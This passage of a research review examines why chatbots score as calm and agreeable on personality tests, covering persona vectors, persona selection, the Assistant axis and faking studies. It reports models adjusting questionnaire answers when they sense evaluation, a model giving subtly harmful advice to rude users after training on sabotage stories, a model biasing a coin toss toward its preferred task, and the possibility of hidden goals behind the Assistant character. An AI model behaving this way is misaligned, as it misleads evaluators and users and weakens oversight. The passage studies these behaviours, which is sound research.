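The first working vectors appeared after 0.22 percent of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Models may represent these traits even earlier, because the method needs coherent text and the earliest checkpoints couldn't write any. The researchers asked a slightly later checkpoint, at 0.34 percent, to continue a text about how Alex would deal with business competitors. The model wrote a bland remark about production without the evil vector, but wrote that Alex killed the competitors when the vector was added.

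Random directions of the same strength had almost no effect on the scores, nor did vectors built after shuffling the labels on the continuations. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large, so they carry information about the persona and don't simply disturb the model.

The personas developed at different speeds. The evil vector was close to full strength almost at once, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that cruelty is common online and easy to write, while jokes take more skill with language.

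The direction for a trait changes during pretraining and varies with the kind of text used to extract it. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. That is far more than chance would give in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it leaves a wide angle between them. When the researchers extracted evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, the three directions had similarities below 0.5 to one another, although each made the model more evil in the other kinds of text. A model seems to have a family of related directions for evil, which later training refines.

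### What survives fine-tuning

The most important evidence for the pretraining view is that vectors from OLMo-3 checkpoints saved very early in pretraining could steer the fully fine-tuned model toward the same personas. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had larger effects. If fine-tuning had built its own representation of these traits from scratch, the early vectors should have had little effect.

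Fine-tuning did change how strongly the model responded to the vectors. OLMo-3's developers trained it first on example replies, then with DPO, the preference method described earlier, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors fell mainly at the DPO stage, and the last stage reduced them only slightly. The effect of the impolite vector had already weakened during training on example replies, which are polite.

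In Tulu 2, by contrast, almost all of the change in TRAIT scores came from instruction tuning and almost none from DPO. Both findings can be right, because TRAIT measures what a model chooses without being pushed, while the OLMo-3 experiment measures how far a push moves it. The preference data may also have differed. Tulu 2's data were nearly balanced between high and low levels of each trait, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the drop in OLMo-3 to preferences against harmful content. Impoliteness, the persona closest to everyday disagreeableness, fits the Tulu 2 pattern.

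The researchers repeated the work on Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model, and found the vectors already present in its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining. Most of the vectors also worked on the fine-tuned version, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, out of about 15 trillion in total, had almost no effect on the assistant.

### Changing the training text

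If traits come from pretraining, different training text should produce different traits. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, tested this on Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta. They continued its pretraining separately on eleven text mixtures of about 69 million tokens each, including court opinions, classic literature, biomedical papers and programming forums, then gave every version a Big Five test of about 1,000 items, scored from 1 to 5.

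| Trait | Original model | Lowest of 11 versions | Highest of 11 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.13 | 2.77 | 3.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 2.93 | 3.46 |
| Extraversion | 3.33 | 2.91 | 3.16 |
| Agreeableness | 3.07 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| Neuroticism | 3.14 | 2.75 | 3.15 |

Every score is close to 3, the middle of the scale. Answers picked at random would average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the standard deviations in this experiment ran from 1.07 to 1.58. With about 200 items per trait, random answering would seldom move an average more than 0.2 from 3, so the largest departures are probably not noise alone. But a tendency to choose one end of the scale could also produce them if a trait has more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items. Extraversion fell in all eleven versions, which looks more like an effect of further training in general than of any particular text.

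Wang and colleagues claim that specific features of language cause specific traits. For example, they link the agreeableness of the version trained on mathematics to mathematicians' habit of writing "we". But that version scored 3.14, compared with 3.07 before the extra training, a difference too small to need explaining. They also never changed one feature of the text while keeping the rest the same, so they can't separate the effect of "we" from that of the other features of mathematical writing. The experiment shows that extra pretraining can shift questionnaire answers a little, but not that those shifts reflect changes in personality.

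Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had much more control in *Alignment Pretraining*, because they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents showing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

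When asked what an AI assistant would do in situations like those in the documents, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option 45 percent of the time, and the model trained with documents about good behavior chose it 9 percent of the time. After identical fine-tuning, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34 and 9 percent. Documents about bad behavior raised the rate before fine-tuning to 51 percent, but after fine-tuning, the model trained with them chose harmful options less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Pretraining can evidently affect how an assistant behaves even after fine-tuning, though not always in the expected direction.

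The effect on personality was much smaller. Tice and colleagues gave the base models the TRAIT questions, with a prompt saying that the respondent was an AI. Big Five scores hardly differed between the training mixes, and they conclude that their documents may have "a fairly narrow effect on general personality". Scores on the three antisocial traits differed somewhat. According to the main text, good examples lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy compared with ordinary text and with added bad examples. However, according to a figure caption, the model with the lowest scores on the antisocial traits had most AI text removed from its training data and bad examples added. If the caption is right, good examples are not the only explanation for low scores.

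These results are not strong evidence against the pretraining view, because the artificial documents were about deception and power, not warmth or worry, and the rest of the training text was largely the same for most of the models. A better clue is that Big Five scores stayed closer to chance for the model trained on little text about AI than for the others. This may mean that a base model learns what an AI is supposed to be like from what people write about AI, or only that this model understood the question less well.

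Minder and colleagues tried to build the assistant's character into pretraining by inserting short first-person reflections on a set of written values into about 10 percent of the documents. They then measured how well the fine-tuned models followed those values, chose between options in moral dilemmas and resisted attempts to make them misbehave. These tests don't measure personality traits, but the results show that a character a model has learned to write doesn't automatically become the assistant's character. The benefits shrank when fine-tuning didn't match the character from pretraining.

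### Portraying a trait and having one

None of these experiments traced a Big Five trait. Evil, impoliteness and sycophancy all relate to agreeableness, which covers sympathy, courtesy and compliance. Humor does not clearly belong to any of the five. Nobody extracted a vector for neuroticism, conscientiousness or openness, although low neuroticism is one of the best-supported effects of fine-tuning. A model could learn cruelty early because fiction contains many villains, and learn conscientiousness in a different way.

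The larger problem is that a model can represent a trait without tending to show it. In the OLMo-3 experiment, the model could write an evil Alex when a description called for one, and it produced evil text without the description when its activations were pushed strongly along the evil vector. Without that push, the finished base model's average evil score was under 2 out of 100.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that pretraining sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume". But a personality score is supposed to measure that volume, or how strongly the model tends to show a trait. If fine-tuning determines how agreeable the assistant is, then fine-tuning explains its high agreeableness score, even if pretraining supplied everything that makes agreeableness recognizable.

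It is also unclear whose tendency a base model's score would describe. Suppose a model gives "Very Accurate" and "Very Inaccurate" a probability of 50 percent each for the item "I worry about things". Its average score is 3, the same as for one moderately anxious person, but the model is predicting a mix of people who worry and people who don't. The greater variability of base models' answers is consistent with this. The middling scores of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B are too, although answers that ignored the items would produce similar scores.

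Defenders of the pretraining view can reply that a crowd still has an average, which may lean toward traits such as agreeableness. Base models already scored above the midpoint for agreeableness and conscientiousness on TRAIT. In a 2023 revision of their paper, Karra and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its fine-tuned successor GPT-3.5-Turbo. Agreeableness was high in both, at 4.19 and 4.41, while emotional stability rose from 2.79 to 3.79. Pretraining may therefore have produced much of the agreeableness, with fine-tuning contributing more to emotional stability. These figures are only suggestive, because a classifier derived them from the models' continuations of inventory items, and scores for a single trait typically varied by around a point.

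Their better reply is that pretraining explains why the traits are linked. Training on patient answers about code can change the answer to "I often lose my temper" only if the model already connects the two, and it most likely learned that connection in pretraining. The same reasoning applies to the models in *Open Character Training* that became less arrogant when researchers trained them to be loving. In OLMo-3, the evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel during pretraining, which may be an early sign of such a link.

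This reply makes the view more plausible, but the view now claims less. Pretraining would explain what the traits are and how they correlate, while fine-tuning would largely explain how strongly a finished chatbot shows them.

### An experiment that could separate the stages

Researchers could test the stronger claim, that pretraining also sets the level, by pretraining one model on text by mostly warm, calm authors and another on text about the same subjects by mostly cold, anxious ones. They would then put copies of each through the warm and cold fine-tuning proposed earlier, which gives four chatbots. If chatbots with the same fine-tuning had the same trait scores regardless of their pretraining, pretraining would not explain the level of the scores. If their scores still differed according to their pretraining, the stronger claim would survive.

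The modest claim needs a different test. Researchers could extract vectors for calm, orderliness and the other Big Five traits from a base model, then add them to its fine-tuned version while it answers an inventory and while it holds ordinary conversations. The claim would be less plausible if those vectors had no effect, or if an effective vector for calm appeared only after fine-tuning. It would also be less plausible if the base model's vector for patience with a confused user had no effect on the fine-tuned model's answers about losing its temper, because the view assumes that pretraining connects the two.

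## The view that models answer as an ideal assistant would

According to the ideal-assistant view, a personality questionnaire measures the character a language model is playing. A model can write lines for many characters, and in a chat it writes those of a helpful AI assistant. Given a questionnaire item, it predicts what that assistant would say about itself, and an ideal assistant would call itself patient, careful and hard to upset. This view could hold even if the model gets its idea of patience from pretraining and its habit of being patient from fine-tuning.

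Some researchers suspect that models also adjust their answers to impress whoever is giving the test. This is a separate claim, because a model could answer as an ideal assistant would whether or not it was being assessed.

### One character among many

In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, set out the idea more fully in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), though they do not claim it is original. In their account, a model learns personas in pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant.

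They distinguish the language model from the Assistant, as one would distinguish an author from a character. In one example, a base model continues a story about Linda, who wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. The model makes David a secret rival for the job, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this well, the model needs some representation of David's ambition, but the ambition belongs to the character rather than the model. Similarly, the Assistant's calm need not be a property of the network that writes its lines.

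A base model can already play a rough assistant if the prompt contains a few sample conversations. Fine-tuning makes the role the default and fills in its details. For every training reply, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would have given it, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In the strictest version of the theory, this is Bayes' rule:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × probability that the character would give this reply.

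Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts out evenly divided between a patient assistant and an irritable one, and that the patient one is twice as likely to apologize when a user's code still doesn't work. Each apology in the training data is then evidence that the character answering is the patient one, and doubles the odds in its favor, so five apologies make them 32 to 1. If the patient assistant would answer 1.5 to "I often lose my temper" and the irritable one 4.5, the model's expected answer falls from 3.0 to about 1.6.

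Marks and colleagues think this strict version goes somewhat too far, partly because fine-tuned models contain a few internal features that their base models lack. They claim only that the Assistant's traits largely determine what a chatbot does.

### What a character would say about itself

Some of the evidence for this view closely resembles questionnaire answers. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These statements are false of a computer program, but a person in the same position might make them. Similarly, a chatbot that agrees with the personality inventory item "Get chores done right away" has no chores to check the answer against, so it can only say what would suit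 its character.

A model can also learn about a character from description alone. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training data included no examples of Pangolin's responses, yet the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. A model that has read many descriptions of chatbots as patient could likewise come to describe itself as patient.

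Marks and colleagues also rely on experiments in which narrow training had surprisingly broad effects. Models trained to slip security flaws into code began to express a desire to harm people. Training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states. These results make sense if the model infers what kind of character would write such replies, a malicious one in the first experiment and a nineteenth-century one in the second. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the broader change disappeared, since supplying the code was no longer a sign of malice.

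Such results are easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so if the models had remained benign, the theory could have attributed that to a careless character. The theory could less easily have explained the opposite result for the bird names, because few modern writers use them. The effect of changing the prompt is also better evidence, because the code stayed the same while what it implied about its author changed.

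### Where the default character sits

If the Assistant is one character among many, it should have a place among the others inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that place in three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and hive, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. They computed a vector for each role from the replies that another model judged to fit it, and one more vector from the model's ordinary replies.

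They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. The main direction was almost the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. On a scale with the two most extreme roles at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the closer end.

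Lu and colleagues also made vectors for 240 traits and compared them with the default Assistant.

| Model | Traits most like the default Assistant | Traits least like it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
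| Llama 3.3 70B | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

Most of this matches the usual questionnaire profile, although the researchers gave no personality inventory. The Assistant resembles calm, conscientious and considerate characters and differs from petty and impulsive ones. Openness fits less well. Chatbots usually score high on it, but Gemma's default character is unlike a poetic or romantic one, and in both Gemma and Qwen the bohemian is at the far end of the main direction. Perhaps the Assistant has the interest in ideas that openness covers but little of the artistic temperament. Or models may call themselves imaginative because an ideal assistant would be. Tulu 2's openness score on TRAIT, which doesn't ask for self-descriptions, fell during instruction tuning.

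One weakness is that the main direction may partly separate replies where the model still called itself an AI from those where it took on a role completely. Lu and colleagues kept both kinds, and the models tended to keep their AI identity in roles close to the Assistant. However, the direction also affects what models do, since pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities completely.

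Gemma's base version had nearly the same directions as the fine-tuned version when it processed text that the fine-tuned version had written. Steering base models toward the Assistant end favored helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. This supports the claim that fine-tuning builds the Assistant from characters the model had already learned, and it is consistent with persona vectors appearing early in pretraining.

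The default character can shift during long conversations. Models drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. A personality inventory also asks a model about itself, so a long one could conceivably change the character it is meant to measure, though one-digit ratings may be too brief to have that effect.

### Traits borrowed from people in stories

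Marks and colleagues expect a model to learn about the Assistant from any evidence about it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether stories that contain no AI can also change the Assistant. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In most, everyone is polite and the advice is good. In a few, the person seeking help becomes insulting, and the helper still sounds friendly but gives subtly harmful advice.

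The researchers then had another model play a user in ordinary chats on topics such as cooking, finance and home safety. When only 100 of the 6,000 stories contained sabotage, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of the chats with a rude user and in none of those with a polite one. After training on good advice alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of the chats with a rude user. The Assistant had picked up a human character's conditional habit and applied it to situations outside the stories.

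The Assistant was influenced more by some characters than by others. In another experiment, helpful characters began talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters began talking about crows. After the model was trained on both, the Assistant was more likely to talk about bees than crows. When a prompt gave the model an unhelpful persona, that persona behaved like the dismissive characters instead. The Assistant was also influenced more by characters from elite universities than by otherwise identical characters from less selective ones, which suggests that the model represents the Assistant as the sort of person who comes from an elite university.

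The researchers note that their findings may conflict with the persona selection model. A story about two people is not obviously evidence about an AI assistant. A small amendment would remove the conflict: if a model learns that helpful people behave in a certain way, it may predict the same behavior from every helpful character, including the one it plays by default.

The sabotage experiment also shows how a questionnaire could miss part of a character. Someone who gives a model a standard inventory is in effect a polite user. The model trained on 100 sabotage stories was harmless with polite users, so it might describe itself as kind in answers that don't reflect how it behaves after an insult.

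### Scores that rise as the test becomes obvious

None of this shows that models try to look good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues looked for this tendency in models that are now several generations old. They gave each model a 100-item Big Five inventory in batches, varying the number of items per prompt. Each batch began a new session, so a model that received one item at a time had little sign that it was taking a personality test.

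GPT-4's scores on the five-point scale became more flattering on every trait when each batch contained twenty items instead of one. The last column gives the change in human standard deviations.

| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
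| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The other models moved in the same direction. When the number of items rose from one to ten, the average shift ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. Paraphrasing the items, changing their order and varying the temperature made little difference. Reverse-keying every item cut GPT-4's shift to 0.54, so a tendency to agree with items may account for part of the effect.

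Salecha and colleagues conclude that the models adjust their answers when they infer that someone is evaluating them. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time when shown five random items. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answers to single items about as much as presenting five items together did. But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 identified the survey less than half the time and its answers still shifted by 0.48.

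The single-item scores suggest another explanation, one that doesn't involve an assessor. All of them are fairly close to 3, the middle of the scale, as they would be if GPT-4 often gave a neutral answer to an isolated statement about chores or parties. Twenty such statements, or an announcement that this is a personality survey, make it clearer that the respondent is supposed to have a personality. GPT-4 may then have answered as its usual, pleasant character.

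Researchers could distinguish the two readings by presenting twenty items as lines for a character in a novel, with no suggestion that anyone will evaluate the answers. If the favorable shift disappeared when the character was described only as an AI assistant, the suggestion of evaluation would be the more likely cause.

### Choosing between equally good answers

People who want to look good can agree with every flattering statement on an ordinary inventory, but looking good is harder when they must choose between two equally flattering statements. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a test from such pairs for nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

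GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each available statement from 1 to 9. In a check on 100 adjectives, both models' ratings correlated at .95 with human ratings. The researchers then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits. The statements in a pair differed in desirability by an average of only 0.03 points. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. Another is "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) and "Dislike myself" (1.02). Respondents mark on a seven-point scale which statement describes them better.

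Each model played 50 invented people with known trait levels. It answered the paired test and an ordinary rating test made of the same 60 statements, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression. The researchers estimated the trait scores under both instructions and measured the effect as

average shift in score ÷ standard deviation of the shifts.

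With ordinary ratings, the instruction to impress moved scores significantly toward the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait, compared with only four with matched pairs. The effect size divides the shift by its spread across characters, so it can be large even when scores move only a little, provided that all 50 characters move together. It can also shrink because a test is noisier, and the paired test collected half as many answers. The paired test still retained information about the characters' traits, since for most models its estimates correlated with those traits at .50 or more, though usually less strongly than the estimates from ratings did.

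The matched pairs have a blind spot, which follows from how Okada and colleagues score them. A respondent's preference within a pair depends on

(pull of the right statement − pull of the left statement) / √2,

where a statement's pull is the respondent's level of the trait multiplied by how strongly the statement reflects it. In every pair, both statements describe the good end of their traits or both describe the bad end. Suppose a model improves its score on all five traits by the same amount. The two pulls then change by about the same amount, and the difference between them hardly moves. The test therefore makes it hard to fake a better character overall, but it would also have trouble detecting a character that really was better overall. It is most useful for finding out which virtues a model puts first.

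### Answers for an employer and a court

Okada and colleagues told the models to make a good impression. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, instead described a situation from which seven models had to infer what would look good. They used TRAIT's questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In the baseline condition, they told the models that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them.

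Two prompts implied that the model would benefit from looking good. In one, it was applying for a job at a psychological treatment center. In the other, a court was deciding whether it was ready to return to society. Two more prompts gave it a reason to look bad. In one, it was being considered for a leadership post that involved harming employees' interests. In the other, it was undergoing a forensic evaluation in which signs of impairment might lead to treatment instead of punishment.

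Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when looking good was an advantage, especially in the job application scenario. All seven scored lower on psychopathy in the treatment center scenario, although several had started near zero. The court scenario had weaker and less consistent effects. When looking bad was an advantage, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores generally rose, again more in the job scenario than in the court scenario, while psychopathy scores followed no clear pattern.

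The researchers summarized the direction of change with an index that works out as

(answers that rose − answers that fell) / (answers that rose + answers that fell + 1).

The index ignores answers that stayed the same. If a model changed ten answers out of 1,000, nine downward and one upward, the index would be −0.73 even though the score had fallen by less than one percentage point. A strong value means the changes were consistent, though they may have been small.

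In a follow-up, Popa and colleagues told the models directly to appear ruthless or severely impaired. When told to appear ruthless, most models scored more than 70 percentage points higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism, so fine-tuning evidently hadn't removed their ability to give such answers. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception because 37 to 61 percent of its answers were missing or filtered, mainly when the prompt told it to appear impaired before a court.

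Neither study shows how close a chatbot's ordinary Big Five answers come to the ones it would give to make the best impression. Okada and colleagues gave the model an invented person to play in every condition. Popa and colleagues' baseline is closer to an ordinary answer, though its promise of privacy is itself an instruction. Most models could still lower their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores from that baseline, so they were not already giving the most flattering answers they could. Their psychopathy scores were often so low that they had little room to fall. Ordinary agreeableness scores could likewise have room to rise or already be near the top.

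A Big Five study could test this by giving a model the same items with no instruction, with an instruction to be honest, and with an instruction to impress. If the model scored 3.8 for agreeableness when told to be honest, 4.8 when told to impress, and 4.3 with no instruction, its default score would be halfway between the two instructed scores.

### Playing a part or pleasing an assessor

In the studies of faking, the prompts change both the audience and the sort of person who seems to be answering. A prompt about a job at a treatment center indicates that someone is assessing the model, but it also suggests an applicant who wants to care for patients, and such people are presumably less callous than average. The leadership prompt likewise suggests a tougher applicant. The model could therefore score lower with the first prompt and higher with the second because it is playing the applicant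 faithfully, without trying to impress the employer.

Fedorinina and colleagues got high neuroticism scores from models told to answer as humans, which raises the same difficulty. If the assigned role caused these scores, they are hard to describe as an attempt to look good. One might expect such scores from a model that changes its answers to suit a more worried character.

An experiment could separately vary the role a model plays and the audience for its answers. The model would take a personality test as a treatment-center nurse and as a ruthless executive, once each in an anonymous survey and in a job application. If its answers differed only between the nurse and the executive, it would be playing roles. If its answers as the nurse were also kinder in the job application than in the anonymous survey, it would be fitting them to the assessor, or at least portraying a nurse who does.

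That last possibility can't be removed entirely, because wanting approval can be one of a character's traits. A model that plays an eager-to-please assistant will give flattering answers by staying in character. In both cases, the remedy for someone reading the score is to find out how much the answers change when nobody seems to be assessing the model.

### If the role never ends

One objection to the ideal-assistant view is that a role played in every conversation may be no different from a trait. A waiter who is cheerful only at work is playing a part, and his family can tell because they see him at home. But a chatbot plays the assistant in every chat, so if it is patient with every user, even difficult ones, calling that patience a role seems to add nothing. Marks and colleagues partly agree, since they treat the Assistant's traits as a good guide to what a chatbot will do.

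A chatbot can leave the assistant role, somewhat as an employee goes off duty. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming file instead of replying as a helpful assistant. The models Lu and colleagues studied could also leave the role during an ordinary chat. Human traits can give way under pressure too, so drift alone doesn't prove that the calm was a role. But it does limit what we can infer from a score, because a questionnaire describes the character that is present when the model answers it.

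The character's traits can also show up outside its own dialogue. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it strongly dislikes, then let the model continue the user's sentence. The model made the coin land in favor of the preferred task 88 percent of the time and against it 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Fine-tuning had changed more than the Assistant's dialogue, which makes its preferences seem less like just part of a role.

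The objection therefore shows that a role need not be superficial, but a character's conduct can still differ from its description of itself. Fictional people, like real ones, can be wrong about their own tempers, and a model that writes a character well may also write the character's mistaken self-image. Some persona instructions change how a model describes itself without changing how it acts.

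### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior the Assistant character accounts for. At one extreme they consider, the language model is a neutral simulator and only the character has goals. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. If the second view were right, an agreeableness score could describe the Assistant accurately without predicting how the model would behave if it stopped playing that character. Marks and colleagues report little sign of such hidden goals outside chats, but they don't think the evidence so far settles the question.

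A possibility between these extremes is that a model has learned to switch characters. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play someone who lies, or it could switch, for that question only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. That character would not be lying, but the user would still be misled. A model might similarly play a serene character when a personality test asks about its feelings and a more erratic one during a long programming task. Its test answers would then be sincere, but the score would describe only the character that takes the test.

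This doubt applies especially to neuroticism scores. Fine-tuned models have some internal features that base models lack, and some of these respond to questions about the model's emotions. In one study, features new to the fine-tuned models made up less than 1 percent of the total, but if some of them govern answers about worry and anger, those answers may reveal little about the rest of the character. Marks and colleagues also warn that a model trained to deny having emotions may learn to play someone who has them and hides them. Such a model would score as calm on a personality inventory.

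They expect that much heavier fine-tuning could make chatbots less like any character from pretraining. Fine-tuning grew substantially during 2025, and they had not noticed the theory becoming less reliable, though they describe this as an impression rather than a measurement.

### Results that the view could not absorb

The role-play view can be made to fit even contradictory answers. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that the equation was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray one character but had contradictory ideas about that character. If defenders of the view explained every contradictory questionnaire answer this way, no pattern of answers could count against it, so they need to say in advance which answers an ideal assistant would give.

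Researchers could test this view on chatbots with known faults. For example, they could ask a model that flatters its users to rate how well "I tell people what they want to hear" describes it, and then how well it describes an ideal AI assistant. If the view is right, both ratings should be low. If the model rated the statement as true of itself but not of an ideal assistant, and did the same for other faults that independent raters had found in its conversations, its answers would describe its own conduct instead of the ideal.

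Researchers could test this view with Lu and colleagues' method by pushing a model's activations moderately away from the Assistant end of the main direction while it answers a personality inventory. If the model answers in character, it should then describe itself as less calm and less conscientious. If its conversation changed but its ratings did not, the ratings would have to come from something other than the character, such as a learned response to questionnaires.

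The claim that models answer to impress an assessor would be easier to disprove. A model would only have to give the same answers in an anonymous survey as in a job application, provided it played the same role in both and the items were unflattering enough to leave room for its scores to change.

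## The view that scores depend on how the question is put

The explanations so far all try to account for why chatbots tend to score as calm, agreeable and conscientious. Supporters of the measurement view question whether they do. If a chatbot that scores as calm on a questionnaire scores as anxious when the layout changes, the calm profile is specific to one version of the test, and neither training nor role-play has to explain it.

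Personality tests can give people conflicting scores too, but a psychologist can then ask the person's friends which score is closer to the truth. With a chatbot, nobody can tell which version of the question got the right answer unless the chatbot's behavior shows it. Averaging over versions doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which versions the researcher happened to include.

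### Three prompts, three profiles

In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave a 300-item personality inventory to ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2, using three prompts that earlier research teams had used. The first prompt listed lettered options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The second numbered the options from 1, "Very much like me", to 5, "Not like me at all". The third asked only for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). The researchers also reversed the options or the scale in each prompt. They ran the models at a temperature near zero.

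The table gives ChatGPT's scores for four of the six versions.

| Trait | Lettered options | Numbered options | Bare scale, 1 = agree | Bare scale, 5 = agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 | 3.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 3.30 | 2.53 | 3.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 | 3.60 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.08 | 2.68 | 3.22 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 3.20 | 2.52 | 3.55 |

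With lettered options, ChatGPT scores as curious, organized, outgoing and very anxious. On the bare scale where 1 means agree, it scores slightly below the middle on every trait. The researchers ran 30 significance tests per model to compare versions of the question. They found differences in 29 tests for ChatGPT, 24 and 26 for the two smaller Llama models, and 19 for the largest. They contrast this with studies in which reversing the options left people's scores unchanged.

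The five traits rise and fall together, neuroticism included, which looks more like a bias toward one end of the scale than a change in personality. The last two columns also give reason to doubt the scoring. Subtracting each score in the "1 = agree" column from 6 gives 3.43, 3.47, 3.53, 3.32 and 3.48, all within 0.2 of the scores beside them. ChatGPT may have given much the same numbers whichever end of the scale meant agreement. Or the scoring may not have allowed for the scale's direction, in which case ChatGPT's answers hardly changed. Gupta and colleagues don't describe how they handled this. The format mattered either way, because even if the scores need flipping, the lettered options produced scores 0.4 to about 1 point higher.

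It is harder to say which part of the format mattered. The lettered prompt asks about "a statement of you", while the numbered one introduces descriptions of some people and asks how similar the model is to each. The two also put the statement in different places. A model could reasonably read them as slightly different questions.

### Counting the answers that change

Gupta and colleagues compared whole sets of answers, which can hide changes that cancel out. Lee and colleagues, who built the TRAIT test, counted items instead. Their measure of prompt sensitivity is

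1 − (items with the same answer in every version) / (all items).

Suppose a model answers five conscientiousness items under three versions of the instructions. The answers here are invented.

| Item | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like order | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Get chores done right away | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Pay attention to details | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Follow a schedule | 4 | 4 | 4 |
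| Am exacting in my work | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Three of the five items keep the same answer throughout, so the sensitivity is 1 − 3/5, or 40 percent. But the trait score is 4.0 in every version, because the two changes cancel out. If every answer in version C had instead been one point lower than in version A, the sensitivity would have been 100 percent and the score would have fallen to 3.0. Sensitivity measures how often answers change but not whether the changes add up to a different profile.

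Lee and colleagues calculated the measure for eight models, using three versions of the instructions, two orders of the options and two wordings of each item. They counted an answer as changed only if it showed a different level of the trait, so on TRAIT a switch between two options that both suit an extravert didn't count.

| Test | Instructions changed | Options reordered | Items paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
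| Big Five Inventory | 37.2% | 62.0% | 22.9% |
| 300-item IPIP inventory | 44.5% | 62.3% | 24.5% |
| TRAIT, Big Five questions | 31.6% | 33.5% | 24.5% |

TRAIT improves on the inventories mainly when the options are reordered, and does no better when the items are paraphrased. The columns are not directly comparable, because the first covers three versions, which offer more chances to disagree than the two in the others. On TRAIT, a model that chose randomly between high and low would score 75 percent in the first column and 50 percent in the others. Relative to these chance scores, the order of the options affects the answers more than the instructions do, although the two raw figures are nearly equal.

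Trait scores can stay much the same when the instructions change. Under the three sets of instructions, GPT-4 scored between 83.7 and 87.8 out of 100 for agreeableness on TRAIT, and between 23.0 and 27.0 for neuroticism. GPT-3.5 was less consistent. Its neuroticism score was 24.2 and 25.8 under two of the prompts but 59.2 under the third, a shift from calm to somewhat anxious.

### Two million answers

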